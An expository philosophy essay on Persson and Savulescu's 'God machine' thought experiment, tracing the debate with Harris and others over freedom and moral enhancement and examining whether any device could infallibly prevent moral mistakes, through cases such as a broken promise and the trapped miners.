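# The "God machine": whether a device could infallibly prevent moral mistakes

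## The God machine story and the dispute behind it

The God machine is an imaginary computer in moral philosophy. It reads the mind of every human being, and when someone is about to commit murder, rape or torture, it changes that person's mind. The philosophers Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson published the story in 2012, during a long argument with the bioethicist John Harris over moral enhancement, which is any intervention meant to make people morally better, such as a drug that strengthens sympathy. The dispute that followed was mostly about whether people monitored by the machine would still act freely, and how much it would matter if they did not. A more basic question is whether any such device could work at all, and whether it could work without ever making a mistake.

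### The argument from mass harm

The idea grew out of a 2008 paper, *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement*, in which Persson and Savulescu worried that science was advancing faster than human character was improving. Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, quotes the five claims that sum up their case. First, it is much easier to do great harm than to do an equal amount of good. Second, scientific progress gives small groups, and even single people, the means to kill millions with nuclear or biological weapons, and cognitive enhancement (drugs or other techniques that sharpen thinking) would speed up that progress. Third, perhaps only a tiny fraction of humanity is wicked enough to want to use such weapons, but in so large a population some people are bound to be. Fourth, a moral enhancement strong enough to "ensure" that nobody uses them does not exist and probably will not exist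 soon. Fifth, until it does, faster science is in one respect a change for the worse.

Persson and Savulescu cited the 2007 shooting at Virginia Tech, where a student with two handguns killed 32 people, most of them within a couple of minutes. They thought it almost never possible to save 32 lives in the same time. They also pointed out that scientists had already built the polio virus artificially and altered mousepox so that it killed every mouse, and that someone might alter smallpox in the same way. They concluded that if safe moral enhancements were ever developed, their use should be compulsory.

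The compulsion follows from the word "ensure". If one killer is enough, a treatment that makes nearly everyone kinder leaves much of the danger in place, because the few people it misses or fails to change may be the ones with the virus. In *Moral Blindness*, Harris (2016) takes the 2008 paper to demand countermeasures that are "foolproof, universal and obligatory", which is a fair reading of the wording he quotes.

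Harris disputed nearly every step. Against the claim that harming is easier than helping, he cited the passenger who jumped on a would-be bomber aboard a flight to Detroit in December 2009. The passenger probably saved the 290 people on board, about nine times the number killed at Virginia Tech, in about the same time. Harris also cited vaccination, since a nurse can vaccinate 32 queuing children about as fast as a gunman can shoot that many people. These examples weaken the claim as a generalisation, but they do less damage to the whole argument, which requires only that one person could kill millions and that nobody can count on someone brave intervening every time.

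Harris's other replies were stronger. He argued that catastrophe can come from incompetence as well as malice, a point he took from the astronomer Martin Rees, who warned that a global village will have its global village idiots. Better motives would not stop them. Harris also objected that Persson and Savulescu wanted to eliminate a risk, but their proposal would at best reduce malevolence, and they themselves said that a very few malevolent people were enough to cause catastrophe. In his view, "There is no such thing as *ensuring* safety", since every human intervention can fail and some failure is arguably inevitable.

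Holding back cognitive enhancement until moral enhancement was ready would also do harm, because people would go on dying of diseases that quicker science might have cured. Gordon and Ragonese argue in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* that the delay would even threaten the development of moral enhancement, which Persson and Savulescu wanted first.

### The freedom to fall and the freaky mechanism

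Harris's most famous objection draws on Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says that he made man "Sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris concludes from this that even God could not have made falling impossible and still left human beings free. In his view, a person chooses in the gap between knowing what is good and doing it. If the person is forced to do good, the good act still happens, but nobody has chosen it, and "There is no virtue in doing what you must." Harris does not object to making people better through good upbringing, teaching and wider reading, and he would welcome a precise intervention that did only good if anyone could produce one. He fears any measure that makes wrongdoing impossible, whereas morality and law only give people reasons to refrain from it.

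Tom Douglas pointed out in *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, his reply to Harris, that believers use a similar argument to explain why a good God permits evil. They argue that the freedom to do evil is worth having despite the evil that results. Douglas answered that moral enhancement need not restrict this freedom. A treatment that weakened someone's temptation to act against their own sincere judgement would be hard to describe as a loss of liberty.

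Pugh (2017), in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, finds that Harris uses "the freedom to fall" sometimes to mean the freedom to choose wrongly and sometimes the freedom to carry out that choice. A person can have one without the other. After his aversion therapy, the hero of *A Clockwork Orange* can still decide to hit someone but falls sick when he tries. A different treatment could leave him physically able to hit people but prevent him from ever deciding to. Pugh reads Harris as holding that a moral agent needs both freedoms, because a choice that can make no difference to the world is empty.

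Persson and Savulescu answered in their book *Unfit for the Future* (2012) with a case adapted from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. In 1969 Frankfurt had attacked the principle that people are responsible for what they do only if they could have done otherwise. Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, repeat their version. You weigh the reasons for and against and decide to do the right thing. Unknown to you, there is a "freaky mechanism" in your brain. Had you been in the process of deciding to do something wrong, it would have kicked in and irresistibly made you decide rightly. As things went, it stayed idle. You could not have decided wrongly, so you were not free to fall. Do you deserve less praise? Persson and Savulescu see no reason why you should, because your decision came from the same deliberation, for the same reasons, as that of a person with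 an ordinary brain. Praise and blame depend on what actually led to the decision, they argue, and an idle mechanism led to nothing. (The case takes for granted that something in the brain gives a decision away before it is complete.)

Harris compared this to sitting in a room without knowing that the door is locked, when you are certainly not free to leave. Persson and Savulescu agreed that you are not free to leave but denied that this settled anything. If you have no idea whether the door is locked, and could try it but don't bother because you want to stay, they argued, then you stay freely. It would be odd if that depended on the state of a lock you freely chose not to check. Harris answered with John Locke, who had used the locked room centuries earlier and held that the man in it stays voluntarily but is not at liberty to go. Both descriptions seem true of the same man, so the two sides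 are left disagreeing about which of them ought to worry us.

### The machine of 2045

The God machine extends the freaky mechanism, which sits in one person's head, to everybody. In *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine*, Savulescu and Persson (2012) describe a great project completed in 2045 with the building of a self-learning computer. The computer monitors every human being's thoughts and intentions, and can alter them within nanoseconds without the person noticing.

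Suppose a man is about to decide to kill his brother. The machine detects this and intervenes, either just before he decides or, in Persson and Savulescu's 2016 version, immediately after. He changes his mind or forgets the idea. Nobody arrests or punishes him, and he doesn't know that anything has happened to him. The machine does the same to every would-be murderer, torturer and rapist, so these crimes end. People can now commit them despite the law, at the risk of prison, but with the machine nobody could commit them intentionally. Persson and Savulescu add that one can imagine it preventing unintentional ones too.

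Most people would never set the machine off, because it intervenes only when an act is wrong enough to cross a threshold. A person can still deliberate about stealing something small or cheating on a tax return, and then do it, without interference. Like the person with the idle mechanism, someone who never comes near a grave crime is monitored all the time but never stopped.

Savulescu and Persson wanted to know whether anything could rationally justify the disgust that most people feel at the idea of the machine. They did not present it as a moral enhancement, which in their sense strengthens a person's motivation to do right. The machine instead takes away the ability to do certain wrongs and leaves the person's character as it was. In 2016 they wrote that it was unlikely to become a reality "in the foreseeable future, if ever".

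### The quarrel over freedom

Savulescu and Persson answered that very little could. Anyone who never tries to commit a grave crime loses nothing in practice, and the rest lose a liberty that the law already denies them. In a passage quoted in the review *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, they wrote that if this is a loss, the absence of victims outweighs it. Harris, who devoted an article to the machine, *How Narrow the Strait!* (2014), was not persuaded that a loss doesn't count if nobody notices it. In 2016 he argued that if the authorities secretly cancelled your passport, you would lose something even if you never travelled or found out, and the reassurance you took from the passport in your drawer would be an illusion.

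Sparrow (2013), in *Better Living Through Chemistry?*, shifted the argument from what happens in a person's mind to relations of power. He borrowed a case from the political philosopher Philip Pettit, in which a slave has a kindly master who could thwart any of his plans but happens never to do so. Most people judge that the slave is still unfree, because he lives at another's mercy. Sparrow argues that the machine has the same power over its subjects, since the technique that blocks a murder could equally redirect any other wish. It therefore removes their freedom altogether, even while it is idle. This objection does not depend on Frankfurt's puzzle, and the reply that the machine rarely intervenes does not answer it, because the kindly master does not intervene either. The objection does not show that the freedom is worth more than the lives the machine would save, and Sparrow allows that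 a sufficiently refined technology might be justified on balance.

### Whether it could work

All of this assumes that the machine works perfectly. In the story it identifies only murders, always acts in time, and never breaks down. A philosopher may stipulate this to isolate a question about value, just as Pettit may stipulate a master who is never unkind. Sparrow called the machine a deus ex machina for this reason and doubted that it could reveal much about the ethics of real technologies.

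The stipulation that the machine never errs affects the verdict, however. Savulescu and Persson weigh a small loss of freedom against the disappearance of victims. That comparison leaves out the surgeon whom the machine mistakes for an attacker and stops in mid-operation, and the victim of a murder it failed to foresee. If every device of this kind must make such errors, the comparison has to be redone to include them. The demand of 2008 was also a practical one, about actual people and actual viruses, so it is fair to ask whether anything could meet it. Harris doubted this too, in addition to his concerns about liberty, and said it was unclear that even a machine with godlike powers of thought could draw the distinctions the story needs. Garry Young, in *Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment*, asks whether the story is even intelligible, given how philosophers ordinarily understand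 the links between belief, desire, intention and action, and he extends his objections to every direct moral intervention by technological means.

The literature describes several versions of the device, and writers shift between them, so the description has to be fixed before these doubts can be weighed. The enhancement discussed in 2008 had to be certain to work, but only against the deliberate use of weapons of mass destruction. The freaky mechanism blocks any wrong decision, however slight, in a single person. The God machine covers everyone but blocks only grave wrongs. By 2016 Persson and Savulescu were defending moral enhancement as a way to make people act morally "more often", a far weaker aim than any of these. Harris accused them of back-pedalling. He had a point about the wording, though they had said in 2008 that nothing capable of ensuring safety was in sight.

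A device that applied the freaky mechanism to every human being, without the threshold, would prevent every future moral mistake. It would stop lies and petty theft as well as massacres, wrongful failures to help as well as wrongful acts, and wrongs done by people sincerely convinced they were right. This report calls that device the guarantee machine. Nobody in this dispute proposed building one, but some of the criticism fits it better than it fits the God machine. For example, Harris complained that the God machine would have kept people from learning from their moral mistakes. That would be true of the guarantee machine, but people could still learn from their smaller mistakes under the God machine.

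The difference also affects feasibility. Murder and torture are comparatively easy to recognise, and a machine that could detect them might still miss a broken promise or a white lie. A proof that a guarantee machine is impossible therefore might not rule out the God machine. But a guarantee machine would also have to prevent murder, so if reading and changing minds cannot do that reliably, a guarantee machine that uses the same method fails too.

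## The authors' case for a machine that blocks only grave wrongs

Persson and Savulescu used the God machine to test whether the disgust that most people feel at the idea has any rational basis. They never claimed that anyone could build it.

Savulescu gave another purpose for the machine in a 2013 public debate in Belgrade, transcribed in *A Debate about Moral Enhancement* (Harris and Savulescu 2015). He called it a science-fiction example meant to show that freedom has limited value. One convincing case is enough to show this. If people should give up the freedom to murder in order to save the victims, then freedom does not outweigh everything else. Savulescu asked the audience to suppose that the machine worked perfectly and that nobody would ever use it for anything else. He then asked them to raise their hands if they would want it to prevent terrorism and murder, and only some did.

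The machine only has to be imaginable to serve either purpose. When the moderator asked whether it would have access to the context of an act, Savulescu answered that it has "perfect information about the world and your mental states". His answer stipulates what the machine knows in the thought experiment, but it gives no reason to think that a real device could have such information.

The 2012 article, which Vagena (2018) translated into Greek as *Ηθική Ενίσχυση, Ελευθερία και το Μηχάνημα του Θεού*, sketches a mechanism. It extrapolates from optogenetics, a real technique in which scientists alter the genes of neurons so that light can control them. In the story, scientists alter human embryos so that every neuron gives off a signal when it fires and responds to light of a matching frequency. A worldwide network, the successor to the mobile phone network, collects the signals and passes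 them to computers trillions of times faster than those of the early 2000s. The article thus explains how a machine might record and change brain activity, but not how it would infer from a pattern of firing neurons that a man intends to kill, or then judge that the killing would be murder.

### Why only grave wrongs

Persson and Savulescu let the machine ignore lesser wrongs because they regard interference with people's freedom as bad in itself, so only preventing something worse can justify it. A killing is far worse than a moment's interference with the killer's mind, but a small theft is not. In the 2012 version the machine also ignores minor lies and infidelity, and whether it intervenes depends on how badly an act would injure a sentient being's interests.

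The authors would therefore limit the machine to grave wrongs even if it could detect every white lie. So they have grounds to reject a machine that prevents every moral mistake, because it would constantly interfere with people to stop wrongs less bad than the interference.

They are less clear about which wrongs the machine should block. The people in the 2012 story disagree about cheating in exams and adultery, and the machine decides to block only acts that would have sent someone to prison, after which the prisons close. But in 2016 the authors listed tax evasion among the lesser wrongs that people could still commit, although courts imprison serious tax evaders. The 2016 version fits their reasoning better, since courts imprison people for many things much less bad than murder. That year they also suggested that an elected assembly could review borderline cases.

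Persson and Savulescu also use the restriction to answer Harris's complaint about learning from moral mistakes, since people could still learn from the lesser ones. They argue that whatever a person could realistically learn from committing the worst acts is not worth the harm. They cite Dostoevsky's Ivan Karamazov, who tells his brother about a couple who systematically abused their small daughter. People have told Ivan that without such things nobody could have known good and evil, and he asks why anyone should want that knowledge if it requires such suffering. If anyone learns from the abuse, it is the parents, while the child suffers for it.

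A philosophy student in Belgrade asked Harris why people who could not make moral mistakes would need to learn from them, since the point of learning from mistakes is to stop making them. Harris answered that ideas about what counts as a mistake change over time. That is a good reason not to let a machine settle disputed questions permanently, but future generations seem unlikely to find a good argument for torturing children. Savulescu added that some mistakes are now too catastrophic for anyone to learn from, such as releasing an engineered virus that kills 20 million people.

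### Comparisons with law, counter-terrorism and God

Harris had compared life under the machine to selling oneself into slavery, but Persson and Savulescu compare it to life under law. The laws of a decent state restrict people but leave them so much freedom that nobody would call them slaves. Persson and Savulescu admit that the machine goes further than law, which people can break, but they think the horror of the acts it prevents justifies this. The 2012 article adds that the machine is gentler than the law in one respect. Prison takes away most of a murderer's freedom, possibly for life, after his victim is already dead, whereas the machine would prevent the killing by removing his intention to commit it.

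The comparison with law does not fully answer Sparrow, who objected that the machine would have power over people even when it was not intervening. Pettit, whose idea of freedom Sparrow uses, thinks that law need not dominate people if they control those who make and enforce it. The comparison therefore helps only if the people under the machine also control it.

The comparison with counter-terrorism is simpler. Most people want the police to discover terror plots and stop them before anyone dies, and the authors describe the machine as a particularly effective way of doing so. In Belgrade Savulescu saw little difference between a programme that constantly thwarted terrorists and a machine that changed their intentions. He also mentioned anti-lock brakes, which take away a driver's freedom to skid. (Harris said that he switches off the traction control in his car because driving is more fun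 without it.)

These comparisons describe the machine's aim fairly, but they make it look easier to build than it would be. The police usually act on things that suspects have done, such as buying chemicals or sending messages, and a court can examine that evidence afterwards. Anti-lock brakes respond when a sensor detects that a wheel has started to lock. The God machine has to act on a state of mind, possibly before the person has done anything.

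Persson and Savulescu then ask why people who are comfortable with the idea of the Christian God should be uncomfortable with the machine. Such a God also knows every thought. If people have a right to privacy, an all-knowing God violates it and cannot be perfectly good, and if they have no such right, the machine doesn't violate one either. The main difference is that God could stop people from torturing children but never does, whereas the machine would. Persson and Savulescu do not count God's restraint as respect for autonomy, because they deny that a right to autonomy covers atrocities.

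A believer might reply that God is incorruptibly good, while a machine might malfunction and cause great harm. The authors answer that a God who lets people torture innocent children may not be perfectly good, and that nobody knows what such a God might do in future. He would presumably not stop a fanatic who wanted to destroy humanity. They write that "[p]erhaps GM [the God machine] would be after all more reliable".

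This argument has some force as an answer to someone who trusts God and dreads the machine, but it is little evidence of how reliable a real machine would be. A God who never intervenes lets every atrocity happen but never stops an innocent person by mistake, whereas a faulty machine could let atrocities happen and also stop innocent people. The authors judge God by what happens in the world and the machine by what its designers intend. Nobody has built the machine, so it has no record to judge. Harris doubted that it would follow its designers' intentions, because a machine capable of the task would have to think for itself.

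### Not an enhancement, and possibly voluntary

Harris also accused Persson and Savulescu of contradicting themselves, since they now said that moral enhancement should only motivate people to do right but still defended a machine that controls them. In *Enharrisment* (2016), they replied that moral enhancement, as they understand it, does not necessarily undermine freedom. The God machine does undermine it, but might still be justified because freedom has to be balanced against other values, such as well-being. *Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment* notes that they had already drawn this distinction in 2012, although Harris treated it as a late admission.

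In the 2012 story, moral enhancement has made people so altruistic and fair that they hardly ever choose to do wrong, and the machine is a backup for when enhancement fails. People who want to keep their complete freedom take extra courses and therapy to rid themselves of evil desires, so that the machine never has to change their minds.

The 2012 article also argues that the machine need not undermine the autonomy of people who connect to it willingly. It compares them to Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens without sailing to his death. He told his crew to tie him to the mast and to tighten the ropes if he begged for release. When he did beg, they respected his autonomy by ignoring him, because he had given the order while he could still think clearly. Someone afraid of his own temper might likewise choose to connect to the machine. The authors would also allow children to be connected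 and let them choose to disconnect when they grew up.

The authors acknowledge that criminals would probably not volunteer, so the state would have to connect some people against their will to abolish serious crime. The authors defend this with John Stuart Mill's principle that a society may coerce its members to prevent harm to others, and they expect widespread moral enhancement to keep the number of people coerced small.

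Harris raised a different problem in Belgrade. A person who disconnected from the machine after a year would have noticed nothing, so he would see no reason not to reconnect. Ulysses remembered what he had begged for and knew that the ropes had held him. A person could understand the arrangement when he agreed to it, but he could not make an informed decision to continue unless someone told him what the machine had done, and in the story nobody knows how often it intervenes.

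### A defence of feasibility

The authors did not argue that anyone could build the machine, so a defence of its feasibility has to be reconstructed from what they did say, starting with its restriction to grave wrongs. A machine that judged every act would have to decide when a white lie is kind and how much people owe to charity, and thoughtful people disagree about both. The God machine only has to recognise, for example, that someone is about to torture a child or open fire on a lecture hall, acts that nearly every moral theory and legal system condemns. Harris's hard cases, such as the parent who kills a child's attacker, show that some killings are difficult to classify, but the machine could leave those alone and still stop many murders, though it would miss some.

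The authors supply the restriction and accept that some acts are borderline. Leaving doubtful cases alone is an addition to their view, and how well it fits depends on how they would weigh a mistake. Suppose that the machine gives a probability *p* that a person is about to commit a grave wrong. Let *H* be the harm that the wrong would do, *F* the harm of the interference itself, and *C* the extra harm done if the act was in fact permissible. On average, interfering does more good than harm only if

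*pH* > *F* + (1 − *p*)*C*.

If the apparent attacker may be a surgeon whose patient will die without the operation, *C* is about as large as *H*, and *p* has to be more than one half even if *F* is negligible. But suppose a mistake would only make someone lose a passing thought, so *C* is close to zero, and *F* is a hundredth of *H*. Then the machine should interfere whenever the probability is more than about 1 per cent, and nearly 99 of every 100 people whose minds it changed at that level of suspicion would have been innocent. The less the authors worry about interference, the more innocent people the machine may alter under their reasoning. To make it cautious, they would have to put a much higher value on leaving innocent minds alone, much as criminal courts do when they require proof beyond reasonable doubt.

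Even when an act is clearly wrong, it may be hard to foresee. Everyone can agree that a massacre is wrong without being able to tell which of the people who fantasise about one will carry it out.

The other part of the defence is that the machine need not be perfect, because the police and the courts are not. The police often arrive after the murder, and courts sometimes convict innocent people and acquit guilty ones. Societies keep both because they would be worse off without them. If the machine missed a murderer, the victim would be no worse off than today, provided that the police and prisons were still there. If it stopped an innocent person, he would usually lose an intention rather than years of his life. A machine that prevented half of all murders and rarely disturbed anyone else would look like a great improvement.

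The authors argue that changing a murderer's mind is better than imprisoning him, but they do not use the failings of courts to excuse the machine's errors. Savulescu came closest to doing so in Belgrade, when an audience member asked how moral enhancement could work unless everyone had it. He said that it would never be universal and that "All you'll ever be able to do is change probabilities." He was talking about enhancement, but the same standard could apply to the machine.

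It is a reasonable standard, but harder for the machine to meet than it first appears. Courts try a small part of the population, whereas the machine would monitor everybody all the time, so even a low error rate could affect a great many people. Someone whose mind the machine had wrongly changed would not know it, and so could not appeal as a wrongly convicted prisoner can. Harris compared this to censorship, where people cannot tell whether the censor is doing his job properly because they never see what he bans. Unless outsiders could inspect a record of the machine's interventions, nobody could establish that it did better than the police, even if it did. A fault in the God machine could also affect every mind at once, whereas the mistakes of courts are scattered among many judges and juries.

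Doing better than the police would not meet the demand made in 2008. Stopping 99 of every 100 murderers would be a great success in preventing crime, but the same rate would not be enough against people trying to release an engineered virus.

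## What a guarantee of no future moral mistakes would require

A treatment that makes people kinder succeeds if they act well more often, whereas a guarantee fails the first time anyone does wrong. Harris had this difference in mind when he accused Persson and Savulescu of back-pedalling.

Either aim can succeed without the other. Pugh quotes Douglas's definition of a moral enhancement as something likely to give a person better motives, taken together, than he would otherwise have had. By this definition, a device that merely stops a man from acting does not morally enhance him, though it protects his neighbours. Conversely, a drug could make everyone more sympathetic without guaranteeing that they make no moral mistakes. Persson and Savulescu themselves say that people often sympathise with suffering they can see at the expense of suffering far away, and that acting well also takes sound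 judgement.

The guarantee would mean that, once the machine starts working, nobody ever does anything wrong or fails to do anything they ought to do. Because a single failure would break the guarantee, the machine would have to meet all the conditions on Harris's list (foolproof, universal and compulsory). It would have to cover even the engineers who maintain it and the officials who control it, since they can do wrong too. Connection could be voluntary for most people under the God machine, but not under this guarantee, which would last only until someone with bad intentions disconnected.

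### Five capacities and a lift to hospital

Suppose Ruth has promised to drive her neighbour Tom to a hospital appointment at nine. At eight, she thinks of ringing him to say that her car won't start. The car is fine, but she wants to go back to sleep. Assume that the lie would be a minor wrong. To prevent it and every other wrong, the machine must read the agent's mind, know the circumstances, foresee the decision and its outcome, apply a correct moral standard, and intervene without doing wrong.

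The machine could not recognise Ruth's lie without access to her mind. She would say the same words to Tom if she had tried the car and the engine had failed, but she would be telling the truth. If she had tried it with the wrong key, she would be saying something false but not lying. The machine would need to know what she believes and wants, because finding the words "ring Tom" in her head would not show whether she intends to deceive him.

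Now suppose Ruth drank heavily the night before and is still over the legal limit, so it would be wrong for her to drive Tom anywhere. A machine with information about her promise and her laziness, but not about the alcohol, would get her out of bed and put a drunk driver on the road. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) describe the opposite error. A couple have been drinking at home when the man becomes violent. The woman runs to her car, but its breathalyser, which has no information about the man, correctly detects the alcohol and prevents the engine from starting.

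Ruth's temptation may also pass. Perhaps on most such mornings she gets up after five minutes. The machine has to predict correctly which mornings will end in the phone call, or it will either interfere needlessly or act too late. It also has to predict the outcome, because the outcome can affect what she ought to do. Tom loses nothing by staying at home if the hospital has cancelled the clinic, but he may lose his life if the doctor would have found a treatable tumour.

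Even with all these facts, the machine could go wrong if it applied a mistaken moral standard. Suppose Ruth has been up all night with a sick child. The machine would have to decide how tired she must be before she may break her promise, and whether she may blame the car to spare Tom's feelings. If it had the wrong view of white lies, it would make the same error about every white lie. Harris imagined a far worse case, in which the God machine concludes that the pleasures of the eye and the flesh lead people into temptation, and so engineers all future children to be blind and incapable of sexual pleasure. Such a machine might have every fact about human biology and behaviour, and its actions would still be right by its own standard.

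The remaining capacity, intervening without doing wrong, is the easiest to overlook. Suppose the machine makes Ruth forget the phone call, and she drives Tom to hospital. If it was wrong to alter her mind for the sake of a lift, the machine has replaced one wrong with another. On Persson and Savulescu's view of interference, whenever nothing gentler could prevent a petty wrong, the machine must either let the wrong happen or do something worse.

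Even if a machine is not a moral agent and so cannot make moral mistakes, the guarantee covers the actions of the people who built it and keep it running. If the power over people that Sparrow objects to is always wrong, then running the machine is a moral mistake, and a machine that worked as guaranteed would have to stop its own operators. Sparrow allows that such power can sometimes be justified, and the guarantee is coherent only if he is right about this.

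Besides the cancelled passport, Harris gives another example of a loss that nobody notices. Many seriously ill people hoard painkillers to have a lethal dose if they need one. Suppose the machine secretly replaces the drugs with sugar pills, and the patients die without ever trying to use them. Harris thinks they have still lost the power to decide when and how to die. Anyone who agrees must count both the machine's precautions and its effects on what people do as possible wrongs.

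A gentler machine might remind Ruth how frightened Tom is, or make her alarm ring again. Few people would object to that, but reminders sometimes fail, and the easier the machine is for her to ignore, the less it can guarantee.

The requirement that the machine do no wrong also rules out putting all of humanity permanently to sleep, which would prevent every human moral mistake. Unconscious people tell no lies, and they neglect no duties if people ought to do only what they can do, a principle that Persson and Savulescu say is compatible with their view of freedom. The philosopher Eric Dietrich went further in a 2001 article that van Wynsberghe and Robbins quote. He thought humans were genetically hardwired to be immoral and proposed that they leave the planet to machines that would behave better.

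Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also quote the computer scientist James Gips, who wrote in 1994 that few human beings live "flawlessly as moral saints", but that a robot could. Gips's robot would only have to get its own conduct right, whereas a machine that guaranteed no future moral mistakes would also have to prevent everyone else from making them.

Even if a machine lacked one of the five capacities, a morning or even a year might pass without a mistake, because Ruth might get up anyway. But that would be luck, and nobody could have guaranteed it beforehand.

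### Omissions and accidents

So far, Ruth has had a dishonest thought for the machine to detect. Suppose instead that she forgets about Tom and spends the morning reading the newspaper. She has no bad intention and hasn't decided not to go. The God machine works by making people change their minds or forget what they were planning, and neither would help here because Ruth's mistake is forgetting.

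To catch the omission, the machine would need a list of everything Ruth ought to do, and would have to notice that she was not thinking of Tom. At any moment she is not doing countless things, and nearly all of these omissions are innocent. When the machine found a wrong one, it would have to make her start doing something, which goes further than blocking an act.

The number of wrongful omissions could be enormous. Persson and Savulescu's example of weakness of will is a person who is convinced that he ought to help the global poor but gives in to the temptation to please himself instead. If he is right that this is wrong, a machine that guaranteed no moral mistakes would have to intervene in many ordinary purchases.

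Unintended harm is just as hard to detect by reading minds. *Not Knowing Everything That Matters*, an article in The Philosophers' Magazine, describes someone who takes a sweet from a baby and throws it in the dirt for his own amusement. The sweet contains a deadly poison, so he unknowingly saves the baby's life. In a second version, a kinder person lets the baby keep the sweet, and the baby dies. A machine that looked only for malice would stop the first person and ignore the second, so the baby would die in both cases.

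*The Case of the Miners* (Andrić 2013) discusses the older example of Oedipus, who killed his father and slept with his mother while trying, on the best evidence he had, to avoid doing either. A machine searching his mind for a plan to kill his father would have found that he was determined not to kill him.

Preventing unintentional killings, which Persson and Savulescu mention in an aside, would therefore require a different kind of God machine. To prevent accidents, it would have to monitor brake pads, medicine bottles and laboratory seals, and monitoring human thoughts would often be no help.

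### Wrong on the facts and wrong on the evidence

The kind person with the poisoned sweet may have done nothing wrong. The magazine article discusses *On What Matters*, a book by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who thought that "wrong" has several senses and that people argue needlessly if they ignore this. Three of these senses depend on whether the act would be wrong in the ordinary sense under a certain condition. For the fact-relative sense, the condition is that the agent knew all the morally relevant facts. For the belief-relative sense, it is that the agent's beliefs about those facts were true. For the evidence-relative sense, it is that the agent believed what the available evidence gave decisive reason to believe, and that those beliefs were true.

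Leaving the baby its sweet is therefore wrong relative to the facts but not relative to the kind person's beliefs. Whether it is wrong relative to the evidence depends on what evidence was available to her. It would be wrong in this sense if, for example, the wrapper had a warning that the sweet was poisonous to infants and she failed to draw the conclusion.

The article considers whether a single sense of "wrong" would be enough if people said what they were taking as given, such as "wrong given all the facts" or "wrong given only what the agent knew". It doubts that "given only" makes sense. A promise may oblige someone to act, but not if she made it under duress, so nobody can say what the promise requires while ignoring everything else. The designers of a machine meant to guarantee no moral mistakes would face this difficulty whichever vocabulary they preferred, because they would have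 to specify what information counts. They would also have to specify whose evidence matters. If "available evidence" includes everything in the machine's memory, and the machine knows everything relevant, the evidence-relative standard becomes the fact-relative one.

In *Predicting Divine Action*, Burling (2018) similarly distinguishes between what a person honestly judges to be right and what she really ought to do. Suppose your only duty is to maximise happiness, and you make tea for colleagues who would have been happier with coffee but are too polite to say so. You have done what you honestly judged best, and nobody can blame you, but you ought to have made coffee. Burling says people fail to do what they really ought to do through either wilful wrongdoing or ignorance. An all-knowing and morally perfect God would never fail in either way.

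The God machine is mainly a remedy for wilful wrongdoing. To guarantee that no one made a moral mistake, judged by the actual facts, a machine would also have to make up for human ignorance. It could not use Burling's standard of honest judgement instead, because that standard depends on the agent's moral beliefs as well as factual ones, and so would permit a massacre by a fanatic who sincerely believed it was right.

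### The mineshaft case

The choice between facts and evidence matters most when the two require different acts. Donald Regan discussed such a case in 1980, and Parfit gave the best-known version, about trapped miners, in an unpublished 1988 paper. Andrić uses a later version by the philosophers Niko Kolodny and John MacFarlane.

Ten miners are trapped together in shaft A or shaft B, and the rescuers do not know which. Flood water is rising, and the rescuers have enough sandbags to block only one shaft. If they block one, all the water goes into the other and drowns anyone inside. If they block neither, both shafts fill halfway, and only the miner lowest down dies.

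| | Miners are in shaft A | Miners are in shaft B |
|---|---|---|
| Block shaft A | 10 live | 0 live |
| Block shaft B | 0 live | 10 live |
| Block neither | 9 live | 9 live |

Let *p* be the probability, on the rescuers' evidence, that the miners are in shaft A. Blocking A saves 10*p* miners on average, and blocking neither saves nine. If the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, a rescuer who blocks one saves five on average, so she ought to block neither. Judged by expected lives saved, she should block A only if *p* is above 0.9.

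Suppose the miners are in shaft A, the guarantee machine has detected this, and a careful rescuer plans to block neither shaft. If the machine goes by the facts, it must make her block A instead, and all ten miners live. If it goes by her evidence, it does nothing, and one miner dies. Now suppose a reckless rescuer is about to block A on a hunch. A machine that goes by the facts leaves him alone, but one that goes by his evidence has to stop him because he is risking all ten lives, and a miner dies who would otherwise have lived.

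No order the machine could give would satisfy both standards. Blocking A is wrong given the evidence, blocking neither is wrong given the facts, and blocking B is wrong given either. As long as the rescuers' evidence stays the same, it would be logically impossible for the machine to guarantee no wrongs in either sense, however much information it had.

The machine could tell the rescuers where the miners are. Their evidence would then agree with the facts, so they ought to block A whether they are judged by their evidence or by the facts. A human bystander who knew and kept quiet would be doing something terrible, so a machine that must do no wrong itself could hardly stay silent. But it would then be supplying information instead of changing intentions. It would have to do this for every decision in which ignorance might lead someone to act wrongly, and it would have to make people believe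 it in time.

Which standard should the machine follow if it cannot inform people? Andrić defends the evidence in the miners' case. Suppose the rescuers block neither shaft and later learn that the miners were in A. They would still think that they had acted rightly, he argues, and if they had blocked A and saved everyone they would still think that they had taken an unacceptable risk. He adds that bystanders should blame a rescuer who saved all ten by luck, and that people deserve blame only for what they ought not to have done. (Some philosophers reject this link between blame and wrongness, as he acknowledges.)

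Andrić also has to explain why it sounds right to say that if the miners are in shaft A, the rescuers ought to block shaft A, and likewise for shaft B. Since the miners must be in one or the other, it seems to follow that the rescuers ought to block one of the shafts, yet they ought to block neither. Kolodny and MacFarlane avoid the contradiction by giving up *modus ponens*, the rule that allows one to infer *Q* from *P* and "if *P*, then *Q*", for ordinary "if" sentences. Andrić's less drastic solution is to take the "if" sentences to state what would be the best thing to happen, which is different from what the rescuers ought to do. A programmer who entered all these sentences as instructions without making this distinction would give the machine contradictory orders.

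Andrić limits his conclusion to the miners. Oedipus seems to support the opposite view, since he judges on learning the truth that his acts had been wrong all along, and Andrić does not resolve this tension. His account of the miners is convincing about what people mean when they say that a rescuer acted wrongly. It is less attractive as a standard for the machine, because people who want protection from disaster care whether the miners live. A laboratory worker who had followed every known precaution might still release a lethal virus. She would have done nothing wrong given her evidence, so the guarantee could hold even if the virus killed millions.

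If the facts determine what counts as a moral mistake, the machine must know circumstances and consequences that no human being knows. If each person's evidence determines it, the machine can ignore many of those, but it must know what that evidence is and what it supports.

### What "mistake" means

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins point out that a machine could make better moral decisions than people only if there were a standard of moral truth by which to judge both. Philosophers disagree about whether such a standard exists, and their answers affect what an infallible machine would be.

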